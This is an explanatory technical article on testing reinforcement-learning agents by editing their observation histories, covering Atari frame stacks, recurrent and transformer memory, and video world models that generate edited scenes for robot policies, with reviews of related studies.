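A saved game may not include the random numbers behind these effects. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, an older interface to ALE, the standard copy leaves them out, and according to a comment in the code, restoring it will not give an identical environment. JuliaHub's documentation of ALE for the Julia programming language recommends this kind of copy for planning, where a program tries out possible futures. A planner with access to the coming random numbers would have an unfair advantage. A tester rebuilding a history, however, usually wants the same random numbers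 every time, and can have ALE include them when saving the game.

| Part of the set-up | Standard copy | Copy with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The game's memory, including ball and paddles | yes | yes |
| Random numbers for sticky actions | no | yes |
| Random numbers for a varying frame skip | no | no |
| Frame stack and merge buffer | no | no |
| Hidden state of a recurrent agent | no | no |

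A copy of the simulator's state will not reproduce the varying frame skip, even if it includes ALE's random numbers, because the frame skip's random numbers come from the Python interface. The simplest remedy is to fix the frame skip at one value during the test.

Sticky actions can make a noticeable difference even over four steps. By default, ALE repeats the last action it carried out with probability 0.25 at every raw frame, according to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. If the agent's action changed at each of the four steps, each new action starts on time with probability 0.75, so all four do in only about 32% of replays. In the rest, the agent's paddle ends up slightly out of place, even if the original game had no delays. The ball's path stays the same as long as it doesn't hit the paddle.

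If the edited and unedited runs both start from a copy that includes the random number generator's state, the delays from sticky actions fall on the same frames in both, so they don't distort the comparison. The tester could also switch sticky actions off, but an agent that trained with them may be used to small delays. The default probability of a sticky action is 25% in versions 0 and 5 of Gymnasium's Atari environments and zero in version 4, so a tester who rebuilds an old agent's set-up in a newer version can introduce randomness without noticing.

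### Which actions to replay

The game needs an action at each of the four steps, and the tester has to decide where these actions come from. Replaying the recorded ones gives the most controlled comparison. The agent's paddle then moves as it did originally, so the edited and original stacks differ only in the ball and the things it affects.

The recorded actions may make no sense in the edited game. Suppose that in Pong the agent was moving its paddle down to meet a low ball, and the tester moves the ball up. The new stack then shows the paddle moving away from the ball, which a good player would rarely do. In Amidar, the recorded actions could walk the player into an enemy that the tester has moved. The mismatch grows with the length of the replay, but four steps last only about a quarter of a second, so in Pong the paddle can't move far in the wrong direction.

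If the agent chooses the actions itself, they will fit better, but the situation will change before the test begins. Suppose the tester moves the ball up by 20 pixels and the agent's paddle follows at 4 pixels per step. After four steps, the paddle has covered 16 of the 20 pixels and hardly needs to move. A tester who recorded only the agent's next action could conclude that the ball barely matters to it. The agent would also choose its first action from the old stack and the next three from stacks that mix old and edited frames, so it might spend those steps reacting to a false jump.

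Combining the two works best for the Pong question. The tester replays the recorded actions for the four steps, then gives the agent control. The agent makes its first decision with a clean stack and the paddle where it originally was. The tester can record that decision and the paddle's path over the next second or so.

A third possibility is to edit the game at the start of an episode and wait. *HackAtari* includes functions that change the memory when the game resets. If the edit comes before the wrapper stores the first frame, everything the agent receives comes from the edited game. This also works for a recurrent agent, whose hidden state would otherwise need separate treatment. But the tester gives up control over the situation the agent faces after the wait. In Pong, for example, a ball that starts in a different place is soon in ordinary play, and the opponent has caught up with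 it. Waiting suits lasting changes, such as a new maze or a missing row of bricks. Because the edited and original games diverge, the tester has to compare averages over many episodes instead of single decisions.

### Interventions in Toybox

Overwriting console memory requires knowing what each cell does. Toybox avoids this by reimplementing several Atari games with adjustable settings for everything in them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used Toybox to check conclusions that researchers had drawn from importance maps. They had collected 46 such claims about agents from 11 papers, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

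They distinguish three classes of intervention. A **distortion** changes the pixels without changing the game or anything meaningful in the picture, like the faint noise that attackers add to images to fool a network. A **semantics-preserving** intervention changes the game but keeps the feature under study, as when a tester mirrors the whole scene. A **fat-hand** intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things. Their example is teleporting the agent, which also changes its distance from every enemy and goal.

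Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on what the test is meant to change. If the test is about the Pong ball's distance from the opponent, moving the ball up changes that distance, but it also brings the ball closer to the upper wall and so changes when it will bounce. Rebuilding the history doesn't prevent these side effects, because a consistent stack of frames can still differ from the original in several ways.

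Atrey and colleagues' best-known test concerns tunnels in Breakout. A player who clears a narrow gap through the bricks can send the ball above them, where it breaks many more. Importance maps often highlight this gap, and researchers had inferred that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in another version also mirrored the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the gap, but it did not. When they shifted the bricks sideways instead, the highlight weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other. They concluded that the highlight depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

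This is good evidence that the maps don't prove the agent aims at tunnels. It doesn't show whether the agent does, because the test measured the maps and not where the paddle sent the ball.

Atrey and colleagues do not say how they refilled the frame stack after an intervention. Their agent used the standard Atari network, so if the older frames in the stack still showed the original bricks, the whole wall would have seemed to jump sideways, which could have changed the maps by itself. If they let the game run for four steps first, the result does not have this problem. Their code is public, so other researchers could check.

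The same uncertainty affects their tests in Amidar. In one, they changed the score on the screen in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps. Every 5 to 20 steps, one change reset the score to zero and another set it to a random number. A third held the score fixed, and the fourth counted it down from 3,000. The agent's reward differed from normal in all four, and the paper singles out the jumping scores as harmful. The agent may have relied on particular score values, or the sudden changes may have disrupted it. Making the score jump once to a new value and then rise normally could help separate these explanations.

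In another test, Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer to the player or farther away at every time step, and found that distance had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted the enemies. Repeated moves like these can fill a stack with enemies that jump from frame to frame. They warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because those agents have memory.

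### Consistent changes can still disrupt agents

A perfectly rebuilt history rules out impossible motion as the cause of a strange reaction, but the agent may still react strangely because the situation is unfamiliar. The altered games in *HackAtari* show how large the effect of unfamiliarity can be. The game itself draws all the frames, and most of the changes apply throughout an episode, so the agents are not reacting to one sudden jump.

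The table shows average scores for PPO agents with four-frame stacks. The last column is for agents that trained on the altered game from the start.

| Game and change | Original game | Altered game | Altered game, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
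| Boxing, agent can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first five rows, the agents that trained on the altered game did about as well as the others had done on the original. A PPO agent with four frames can therefore learn the altered games, and the drops come from the mismatch with training. But in Kangaroo, even the agents that trained without monkeys scored zero. Punching monkeys is an easy way to earn points, and removing them takes that away, so a score of zero there doesn't show that the agent was confused.

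Most of these changes alter the rules. In ordinary Pong, for example, the opponent never stands still while the ball flies away from it, however smooth the frames are. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is closer to a rebuilt history because it changes the situation but not the rules. Players normally reach later mazes by clearing earlier ones, so this state is possible in the original game, though a weak agent may never have encountered it. The PPO agents still lost about 80% of their score.

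In their larger study the following year, Delfosse and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of over 33 games and tested more kinds of agent. All of them did worse overall on the altered games. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that learn directly from pixels, still lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games. About 130 people played the same 15 games and, on average, improved in 13 of them. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where their scores still fell much less than the agents' did. The researchers suspect the drop in Ms. Pac-Man came from tiredness or from habits that did not suit the new maze.

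Agents that receive lists of objects instead of pixels did better. Changes of colour hardly affected them, but most changes to how the games work still caused large drops in performance. One type, based on decision trees, lost only about 20% overall. None of these agents has to find the objects in a picture, so misreading the pixels can't fully explain such failures.

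## Editing the inputs of recurrent agents

A four-frame stack drops an edited frame after four decisions, but an edit can stay in a recurrent agent's hidden state indefinitely. How quickly it fades, if it fades at all, depends on what the network has learned.

A toy memory shows how this works. Suppose it stores two numbers, the ball's last position and an estimate of its speed, and updates the estimate at each step:

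new estimate = ½ × old estimate + ½ × (newest position − last position)

The ball has been moving at 3 pixels per step for a while, so the estimate is 3 when the tester moves the ball 20 pixels forward.

| Step | Position, one-off edit | Estimate | Position, sustained edit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 59 | 13 | 59 | 13 |
| t+1 | 42 | −2 | 62 | 8 |
| t+2 | 45 | 0.5 | 65 | 5.5 |
| t+3 | 48 | 1.75 | 68 | 4.25 |
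| t+4 | 51 | 2.38 | 71 | 3.63 |
| t+5 | 54 | 2.69 | 74 | 3.31 |

The error halves at every step and takes five steps after the edit to fall below 0.5. The two edits cause errors of the same size, but from step t+1 the one-off edit makes the ball seem too slow and the sustained edit makes it seem too fast.

A memory that gives more weight to the past is less affected by one-off edits but takes longer to adjust to sustained ones. If it keeps nine tenths of the old estimate instead of half, a sustained edit causes an initial error of only 2, but the error takes 14 steps to fall below 0.5. After a one-off edit, the jump back almost cancels the jump forward, and the error is down to 0.2 one step later.

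A trained network may forget faster or slower than either version, and it may store some information indefinitely. For example, if it counts the points played, an edit that makes the ball jump to the centre could add a point to the count, and no later frame would correct it.

### How long trained agents remember

Hausknecht and Stone found early evidence that a recurrent agent can keep track of a ball it can't currently see. They used flickering Pong, in which the screen randomly goes blank. Their recurrent agent scored 12.1 on average, while a DQN agent that received the last ten frames together scored −9.9. Pong was an exception, though, and the recurrent agents had no consistent advantage across ten flickering games. The scores also don't show how quickly an agent recovers from a false ball position, because a blank screen only withholds information and doesn't contradict the agent's memory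 as a moved ball would.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They recorded trained agents playing simple games, added noise to a single frame, and ran the altered recording through the network again. The other frames stayed the same, so any later change in the output had to come through memory. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, one noisy frame could still change the agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. That agent used a recurrent layer called an LRU and had learned the game almost perfectly. At Pong's 15 decisions a second, 100 steps would be nearly seven seconds.

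Wang and colleagues also shuffled the first few frames of some recordings, leaving each frame itself unaltered, and later outputs changed much as they had with a frame full of noise. A lasting effect may therefore not require an input as strange as noise, though the effect of misplacing the ball in Pong might still fade sooner. They show examples rather than averages, so it is unclear how often an edit's effect lasts this long.

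The researchers suspect that the agents had learned to rely on irrelevant history. In versions of the games where the current screen contains everything the agent needs, an ideal agent would ignore earlier screens. But screens from the first two thirds of an episode still considerably influenced the agents' value estimates. This happened with all seven kinds of memory they tested.

Other agents recover well. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise directly to the hidden states of trained agents. In mazes and many of the arcade-style games they tested, the hidden state soon returned to its usual path. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving objects that the agent doesn't control.

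The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues disturbed agents that had settled into repeating the same successful route, so each new episode supplied nearly the same observations and helped restore the memory. Pong rallies repeat less, and the agent controls neither the ball nor the opponent, so Pong may be more like Bossfight than a maze.

Some tasks reward an agent for remembering much longer. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemJev*, trained a planner that tells a robot what to do next and keeps its visual history in a recurrent memory. In nine tasks, the robot first received a video with information it would need later. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video ended, the planner still chose the right next step 70.6% of the time, compared with 30.6% when the researchers rebuilt its memory from only the last eight frames. The planner received a frame about every 0.8 seconds,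 so it had retained the information for roughly 60 to 80 frames.

A tester can measure how long an edit affects a particular agent through its memory by copying the design of the noise experiment. They run the network twice over the same recorded frames, once with a one-off edit and once without, and compare the action probabilities at every later step. The frames are recorded because an agent that plays on after the edit may move its paddle differently, which would also change the later frames.

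### Transformer policies

A transformer policy keeps past observations as separate items and weights each one, so it can work without a hidden state. If it uses only the last 16 observations, a tester can treat them like a frame stack of 16, and a one-off edit disappears after 16 decisions, or about one second in Pong.

*CroSTAta* (2025) trained one such policy on robot tasks with 15 past steps and then tested it with fewer. Its success rate fell only modestly at inserting a peg and sometimes rose at stacking cubes. The training masked parts of the history, which may have prepared the policy for gaps. The tests removed past observations but did not falsify any, so the policy could still be sensitive to an edit that moves an object.

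Transformers can also be sensitive to altered histories. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames given to a transformer playing CartPole, its later outputs changed too.

The software can also extend a transformer's memory beyond its window. Many programs store intermediate results for each past observation instead of recalculating them. In a network with several layers, those results can contain information from observations that have since left the window. A tester who replaces a past frame must therefore recalculate the results for that frame and every later one.

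### Four ways to handle the hidden state

Suppose again that the tester wants to show the ball at 59, moving at 3 pixels per step, when it is really at 39. The tester can do this with a recurrent agent in four ways. The table gives the toy memory's speed estimate, which should be 3, at the moment of the decision.

| Procedure | Estimate | Assumes | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the newest frame, keep the old hidden state | 13 | the memory contains nothing that conflicts with the edit | the ball seems to jump |
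| Edit the newest frame, reset the hidden state to zero | 0 | the agent can act well without a past | speed and other useful information are lost |
| Replay eight edited frames | 3.08 | older frames no longer matter | the replay is too short |
| Edit every frame from the start of the episode | 3.00 | the tester can keep the whole episode consistent | the tester can't choose the situation freely |

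**Keeping the old hidden state** is the easiest procedure and suits questions about sudden changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used it in a well-known method for making importance maps, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They trained recurrent agents that received one frame per step. To find out which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one small region at a time and measured how much the network's action scores changed. Their formula blurs only the newest frame, so the network combines each blurred frame with a hidden state built from unedited frames.

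In one of the Pong maps, the ball was approaching the agent's paddle, but the map highlighted the paddle and hardly anything else. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and opponent move predictably, so the agent needs little information about them from each frame. That is plausible, but the agent may still have been using the ball. If its memory contained the ball's position and speed from earlier frames, blurring the ball once would remove almost no information. The toy memory, for example, could calculate that a ball last at 36 and moving at 3 should now be at 39. A better test of whether the agent uses the ball would be to blur it in every frame for a second or two.

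They also tested the agent's memory by shrinking the LSTM's cell state, which stores information over time, by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the agent's output most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the agent might be more sensitive to any change at that moment, so the result does not establish that memory matters most then.

**Resetting the hidden state to zero** prevents any conflict between the edit and the past by erasing the agent's memory of the past. In the toy memory, the first frame after a reset has no earlier position to compare with, so the speed estimate stays at 0. If the software also set the last position to zero, the ball would seem to have travelled 59 pixels in one step, and the estimate would be 29.5. How a network responds to a zero state depends on its training, so zero does not necessarily act as an empty memory.

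Most recurrent agents encounter a zero hidden state only at the start of an episode. Hausknecht and Stone instead trained their flickering Pong agent on sequences that began at random points in a game, with the hidden state set to zero each time, so it had practised starting in the middle of a rally. Resetting the hidden state mid-game is probably safer for an agent trained this way than for one that always carried its memory forward from the first frame.

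Resetting the memory of the robot planner in *MemJev* cut its average success over 16 tasks from 57.3% to 26.8%. The researchers cleared the memory before every decision and rebuilt it from the last eight frames. A planner trained from the start with only eight frames reached 38.2%, so losing the older information can't explain the whole drop. Part of it seems to come from giving a network a kind of memory that it never had in training.

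Park and colleagues also replaced the planner's memory with one from another episode of the same task, which lowered the success rate to 36.6%. The effect varied with the type of task. Success fell from 65.3% to 28.0% in tasks where the robot had to identify an object or place from earlier events, but only from 49.5% to 45.0% in tasks where it had to track hidden objects.

**Replaying an edited history** means running several edited frames through the network in order, so that the network builds its own hidden state to match them. The frames can come from the simulator or from drawing the ball in a new place in each recorded frame. This is usually the best choice for the Pong question.

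The idea resembles a training method called burn-in. Some agents learn from stored sequences of earlier play, and the software can save the hidden state with each sequence. But the network changes during training, so the saved state no longer matches what the current network would have produced. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied these stale states in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced an agent called R2D2. With burn-in, the current network processes the start of a sequence only to rebuild its hidden state, then learns from the rest. When a tester edits past frames, the network stays the same, but the saved state is stale because it summarises frames that are no longer in the edited history.

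A tester who replays edited frames to a recurrent agent must also supply everything else its memory normally receives. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent whose memory takes in each observation together with an action, so the tester must pair the edited frames with actions that fit. For example, the history is inconsistent if the frames show the agent's paddle moving up while the replayed actions are for moving down.

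**Editing from the start of the episode** ensures that the agent has no memory of unedited frames. Like a simulator edit made at reset, it suits lasting changes better than the Pong question. If the tester draws the ball 20 pixels too high throughout a game, the ball appears to bounce at the wrong heights in every rally, and the agent's memory accumulates impossible events.

Whichever procedure the tester uses, each test should run on a copy of the hidden state, because otherwise one edit can influence the next. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, the cell state and the layer's output, and the tester has to copy or reset both.

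### How many frames to replay

The tester can find a suitable length by trying longer and longer replays, for example 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames, until the action probabilities at the decision stop changing. Every replay should end with the same edited frame. The next table shows the toy memory's estimates for replays that start from the old hidden state and for replays that start from zero.

| Edited frames replayed | Starting from the old state | Starting from zero |
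|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 3.08 | 2.98 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Replaying four frames from the old state still leaves an error of 1.25, although four frames would be enough for an ordinary stack. The false jump has moved to the start of the replay, and its effect takes time to fade. Starting from zero avoids the jump, but the memory then has to build up its speed estimate from nothing. Running both versions is a useful check, because the replay is too short if they still disagree.

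The required length depends on how quickly the network forgets. Li and colleagues call a memory contractive if two different hidden states that receive the same inputs move closer together at every step. If the distance shrinks to at most λ times its previous size each step, it is at most λⁿ times its original size after n steps. The toy memory's speed error shrinks this way with λ = 0.5, so it falls below a twentieth of its starting value after five steps. With λ = 0.9 this takes 29 steps, and with λ = 0.99 it takes about 300, which is 20 seconds of Pong.

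Action probabilities that stay stable as the replay gets longer can still be misleading. If a robot needs to remember a video from a minute ago, replays of 8 and 16 frames may give the same answer because both leave the video out. The tester can catch this by replaying the unedited frames from a zero state and comparing the action probabilities with those the agent originally produced with its full memory. If they don't match, the replay is too short or something is missing from it.

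A long replay can also settle into the wrong behavior. Li and colleagues started trained networks from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed them the observations from one recorded episode. Many of the networks settled into a stable cycle, but in most of these cycles their actions did not match the recorded ones. Random hidden states are an extreme starting point, and a zero state may cause less trouble, but this is another reason to check the replay on unedited frames first.

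In Pong, the game limits how long a replay can be. A ball moving at 3 pixels per step crosses the 84-pixel screen in 28 steps, so a longer replay will include a paddle hit or a new point. If the ball is drawn into the frames, it would bounce where there is no paddle. If it is simulated, the opponent would chase it throughout the replay. Assuming, as before, that the opponent moves 2 pixels per step, a gap of 20 pixels at the decision requires a gap of 76 pixels 28 steps earlier, which is almost the full height of the screen.

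For an agent with a long memory, it may be better to begin the edit when the ball could plausibly go anywhere, such as at the start of a point. The tester keeps the agent's genuine hidden state from before the point, changes the direction of the new ball in the simulator, and lets the game run. The old memory doesn't conflict with the new path, so it doesn't need to fade. The tester still has to keep the opponent away from the ball, and the agent's memory will include the opponent's unusual behaviour.

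## Generating edited histories with learned video models

A tester who studies a driving network or a real robot often has only recordings, and no game memory to overwrite. They can still edit a few recorded frames and let a video world model continue from there. Such a model is a neural network that has learned from recordings to generate the next frames from earlier frames and actions. *DriftWorld* (2026), which presents one for robots, defines the task as

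(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₙ) ~ W(oₜ₋ₘ, …, oₜ; aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

where W is the model, the o's are observations, the a's are actions, and ~ means that the model draws one possible future at random. For a longer clip, the software feeds the generated frames back in as history.

Editing every frame separately gives each frame its own small error. If an image editor misplaces the Pong ball by about 1 pixel in each frame, independently, the step between two frames is off by about 1.4 pixels. That is almost half the ball's real movement of 3 pixels, so the ball seems to jitter. A world model instead generates each frame as a continuation of the previous ones. If one frame has the ball a pixel too far along, the next frame starts from there, and the step stays close to 3 pixels. But the errors add up over time. A ball that moves 0.2 pixels per step too fast follows a smooth path but is 4 pixels out of place after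 20 steps.

Editing each frame separately works best for removing objects, because a missing object has no motion to keep consistent between frames. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) painted pedestrians out of recorded driving pictures and compared the paths that six driving networks planned from the original and edited versions. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited pictures. Painting similar patches onto empty road had at most 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, so traces of the editing explain only a small part of the result. The team edited only the front camera's picture, so they left out scenes in which another camera also showed the pedestrian.

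World models differ in how much history they use. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), some continue from the latest frame alone, while UniSim uses the last four. Neither a world model nor an agent can determine the ball's speed from a single frame.

Having several real frames to start from matters less when the agent's actions cause most of the motion. The model in *Inertial Video World Models* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) receives one real frame and then relies on its own memory. At each step, it moves the stored parts of the scene along their predicted paths and then draws what is new, because redrawing everything lets small errors build up. On recordings of a robot driving outdoors, its next 32 frames were closer to the real ones than those of the models it was compared with, some of which received four frames. The robot's actions largely determine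 how the view changes in these recordings, but they don't determine the path of a ball already in flight.

### Steps for a generated test

The procedure resembles the one for a simulator, except that the tester has to put the starting speed into the pictures.

1. Choose a recorded clip that ends a few steps before the decision of interest, and edit its last frames consistently. If the Pong ball should be at 59 after four generated frames, the edited ones should show it at 38, 41, 44 and 47.
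2. Measure the ball's speed in the edited frames. If the model accepts only one frame, supply the speed as a separate input, if it has one, or choose a scene in which nothing is moving yet.
3. Generate at least as many frames as the policy's stack holds, using the recorded actions.
4. Fill the stack with generated frames and record the policy's output. To study its later behaviour, let its own actions drive the model from then on.
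5. Pass the unedited clip through the same model, with the same actions and random noise, and compare the policy's outputs for the two generated clips.

The tester needs to compare the edited clip with an unedited clip generated by the same model, because generated frames differ from camera frames in sharpness, colour and small details. A policy may react to these differences, so comparing the edited clip with the original recording would not separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the model. The tester can measure the model's effect by also giving the policy the original recording. If the policy acts differently on the recording and the unedited generated clip, the model is a poor choice for testing that policy.

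A video model can continue a correct start incorrectly. Ordinary Pong games contain hardly any frames in which the ball is far from the opponent's paddle. Given such a frame, a model trained on those games might move the paddle toward the ball, as the game would, or it might bend the ball's path toward the paddle. Either way the ball ends up near the paddle, as it usually is in training, so the tester has to measure the positions of both objects in the generated frames.

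### How errors in the starting speed affect an edit

In *FORCE*, Sood and Lee (November 2026) measured how well edits work when a model receives only video and must estimate all motion from it. Their videos show four objects moving in a box, with springs linking some of them. The simulator that produced the videos could replay each scene with the same edit to show its true effect.

The model uses 16 frames to locate the objects, estimate their velocities and compute eight numbers for each pair, which describe how the two objects affect each other. From these it derives two coefficients, α and β, and calculates the force between two objects at distance d as

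force = αd − β

The force is zero at d = β/α, the spring's natural length. The model then computes the motion step by step, using the same rules of motion as the simulator.

Sood and Lee edited the springs rather than the objects' positions, by overwriting α and β for one pair of objects. The model kept the new values for the whole clip. When they let it re-estimate the springs from the predicted motion at every step, the edits faded, and the score for removing a spring fell by 80% within ten steps. A video model that keeps unedited frames in its history could similarly undo a tester's edit.

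To score an edit, they ran the model with and without it and took the difference between each object's two final positions. This is the predicted effect of the edit, and the same calculation in the simulator gives the true effect. They compared the directions of the two effects by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An object that the edit should move but the model leaves unaffected counts as zero. The score is therefore

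score = share of objects with a predicted effect × average cosine for those objects

For removing a spring, the model predicted an effect in 81.7% of cases with an average cosine of 0.239, and multiplying the two gives a score of 0.195. Scoring the difference matters because the model's ordinary prediction error was 1.5 to 11 times as large as the true effect of an edit, so a direct comparison of edited clips would mostly have measured that error. However, cosine ignores size, so predicting a movement of 1 pixel in the right direction scores as well as predicting the correct movement of 10 pixels.

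The next table compares the scores on new videos with those of the same design trained and tested on exact positions.

| Edit | From video | From exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a spring | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Change a spring's length | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Copy another spring's length | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Add a spring | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The best result from video, for changes of length, is less impressive when compared with a simple rule. The rule pushes the two objects in the plausible direction without using any model, and it scored 0.29, compared with 0.37 for the model on the same clips. For the other three edits, the rule scored close to zero.

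To find out why video did so much worse, Sood and Lee took the case where a spring is removed and replaced the model's estimates with the simulator's true values, one after another.

| True values supplied | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | |
| Which pairs have springs | 0.248 | +0.053 |
| Also the starting velocities | 0.375 | +0.127 |
| Also the starting positions | 0.348 | −0.028 |

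Knowing the true velocities improved the score more than twice as much as knowing the springs perfectly. The velocities estimated from video were off by 65% of the true magnitude, compared with 100% for assuming that nothing moved. Using optical flow instead, which tracks how patches of the picture shift between frames, gave an error of 67%, and estimating from all 16 positions gave 81%.

Positions matter more than the small drop in the last row might suggest, because velocity estimates depend on them. In a second experiment, Sood and Lee trained the model on true positions with random noise added. As the noise increased, the score fell slowly at first and then steeply. Beyond about 1.7 pixels of noise, the model predicted motion less well than the assumption that no forces act, and the system that located objects in the video was off by 3.8 pixels.

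The objects were about 36 pixels wide, so few people would notice a 4-pixel error in a still picture. An edited video can therefore look right in every frame and still show the wrong motion. The problem is worst for subtle edits. In the fifth of cases where removing a spring had the smallest true effect, the average score was −0.06, so the predicted effect pointed the wrong way slightly more often than the right way. In the fifth with the largest true effect, the average was 0.42.

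Testers can reduce this problem by editing more than two frames. If each frame has an independent error of 1 pixel, the speed estimated from two frames is off by about 1.4 pixels per step, compared with about 0.45 for a line fitted to four frames. This helps as long as the object moves steadily. In the FORCE videos, springs and walls kept changing the objects' speeds, which may be why the estimate from 16 positions was worse than the one from two.

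### Robot policies in edited scenes

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that edits scenes for a two-armed robot. An image generator changes an overhead picture of a table to match a written description, for example by adding a soft toy. A version of Google's video model Veo 2 then generates matching views for the robot's other three cameras. The team validated the system with more than 1,600 real trials.

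Another version of Veo 2 generated the next stretch of video from these four pictures and the robot's planned movements. The policy chose its next movements based on that video, and the cycle continued for eight seconds. People then judged whether the robot had completed its task. The researchers also rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the same policies in them.

A single starting frame was probably enough because objects on a table normally start at rest, so the correct starting speed was zero.

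For the best policy, the researchers compared four kinds of edit. The model predicted that adding toys, small or large, would lower the success rate least, that a new background would lower it more, and that making the object to pick up an unfamiliar one would lower it most. Real trials largely confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. This correlation is a rough estimate because it comes from very few conditions. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

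The videos added to the success rates by showing what the policy did wrong. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy reached for a banana. A tester can learn more about what the policy responds to from seeing this mistake than from just knowing that the trial failed.

The system also made mistakes of its own. In one clip, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, lists similar errors, including objects that vanish, teleport or pass through one another. A generated history can therefore contain the same impossible motion as a badly edited frame stack.

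Other evaluations also found that predicted success rates correlate with real ones but are often inaccurate. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for a model trained on a robot's unsupervised play. The models in *BridgeV2W* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, the opposite of the error in the Veo study. Even the ranking of policies can depend on how the model compresses video. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), a model with one common compression method rated a weaker version of a robot policy above a stronger one, while models with two other methods ranked them correctly.

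Agreement on ordinary scenes doesn't guarantee agreement on edited ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations. Edits are meant to create such situations, so the rebuilt scenes in the Veo study are valuable.

### When the model turns failures into successes

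Robot policies and world models often learn from the same kind of recordings, in which a person guides the robot and the task nearly always succeeds. As a result, errors in one can hide errors in the other. If an edit makes a robot close its gripper beside a cup, the model may still show the cup rising, because that is what usually followed a closing gripper in its training data. The policy then receives the same frames as after a good grasp and continues as usual.

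Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *World Models Dream of Success* by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance so that the gripper let go too early. They ran the altered actions in a simulator to find out which failed. On 484 failures from one set of tasks, a model with further training on the official data predicted success about 80% of the time. Its average ratings for successful and failing actions differed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two tests with a real robot arm, the model's predicted final picture was closer to success than to failure for all 15 failed attempts in one test and 12 of 15 in the other.

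Training on the altered runs reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run, and the figures for the real arm to between 4 and 6 of 15. In a matched comparison, failures made by altering successful runs separated the ratings by 0.124, compared with only 0.014 for failures from the robot's own attempts. The retrained model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%.

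Comparing an edited clip with an unedited one removes the video model's bias only if the bias is the same in both. Suppose an edit lowers a policy's true success rate from 80% to 40%, and the model turns half of all failures into successes. The predicted rates are then 90% and 70%, so the edit seems to lower the rate by 20 points instead of 40. *GroundedDream* (2026) found this pattern when comparing versions of a policy. Two models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which made the differences look too small. In *DreamTrue* (2026), additional training on altered actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

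Automated judges can add the same error. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows three clips in which the scene hardly changed, yet a language model scored them 4 or 5 out of 5 for completing the task.

### Drift and lost events

The model takes its own generated frames as history, so small errors in them can grow. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in 40-second clips of robots at work. The table shows how closely the generated frames matched the real recordings, in decibels (higher is better).

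| Model | 0–8 seconds | 16–24 seconds | 32–40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 14.1 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 |

SVD and Wan 2.1 were almost equally accurate at first, so a good short clip is weak evidence that a long one will be good. In the models without added memory, the viewpoint wandered and objects lost their identity. The added memory permanently keeps the first frame, along with summaries of the recent and more distant past. A tester using such a model should check that the permanent frame is an edited one, since an unedited frame could make the scene drift back toward its original state.

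Ma and colleagues found that models with more stable backgrounds tended to reproduce the real outcomes less well, partly because a frozen video scores perfectly on stability. Drift matters little for a Pong agent that sees a stack of four frames, because the model only has to generate four frames. It matters more for recurrent agents and for measuring success rates, which need longer clips.

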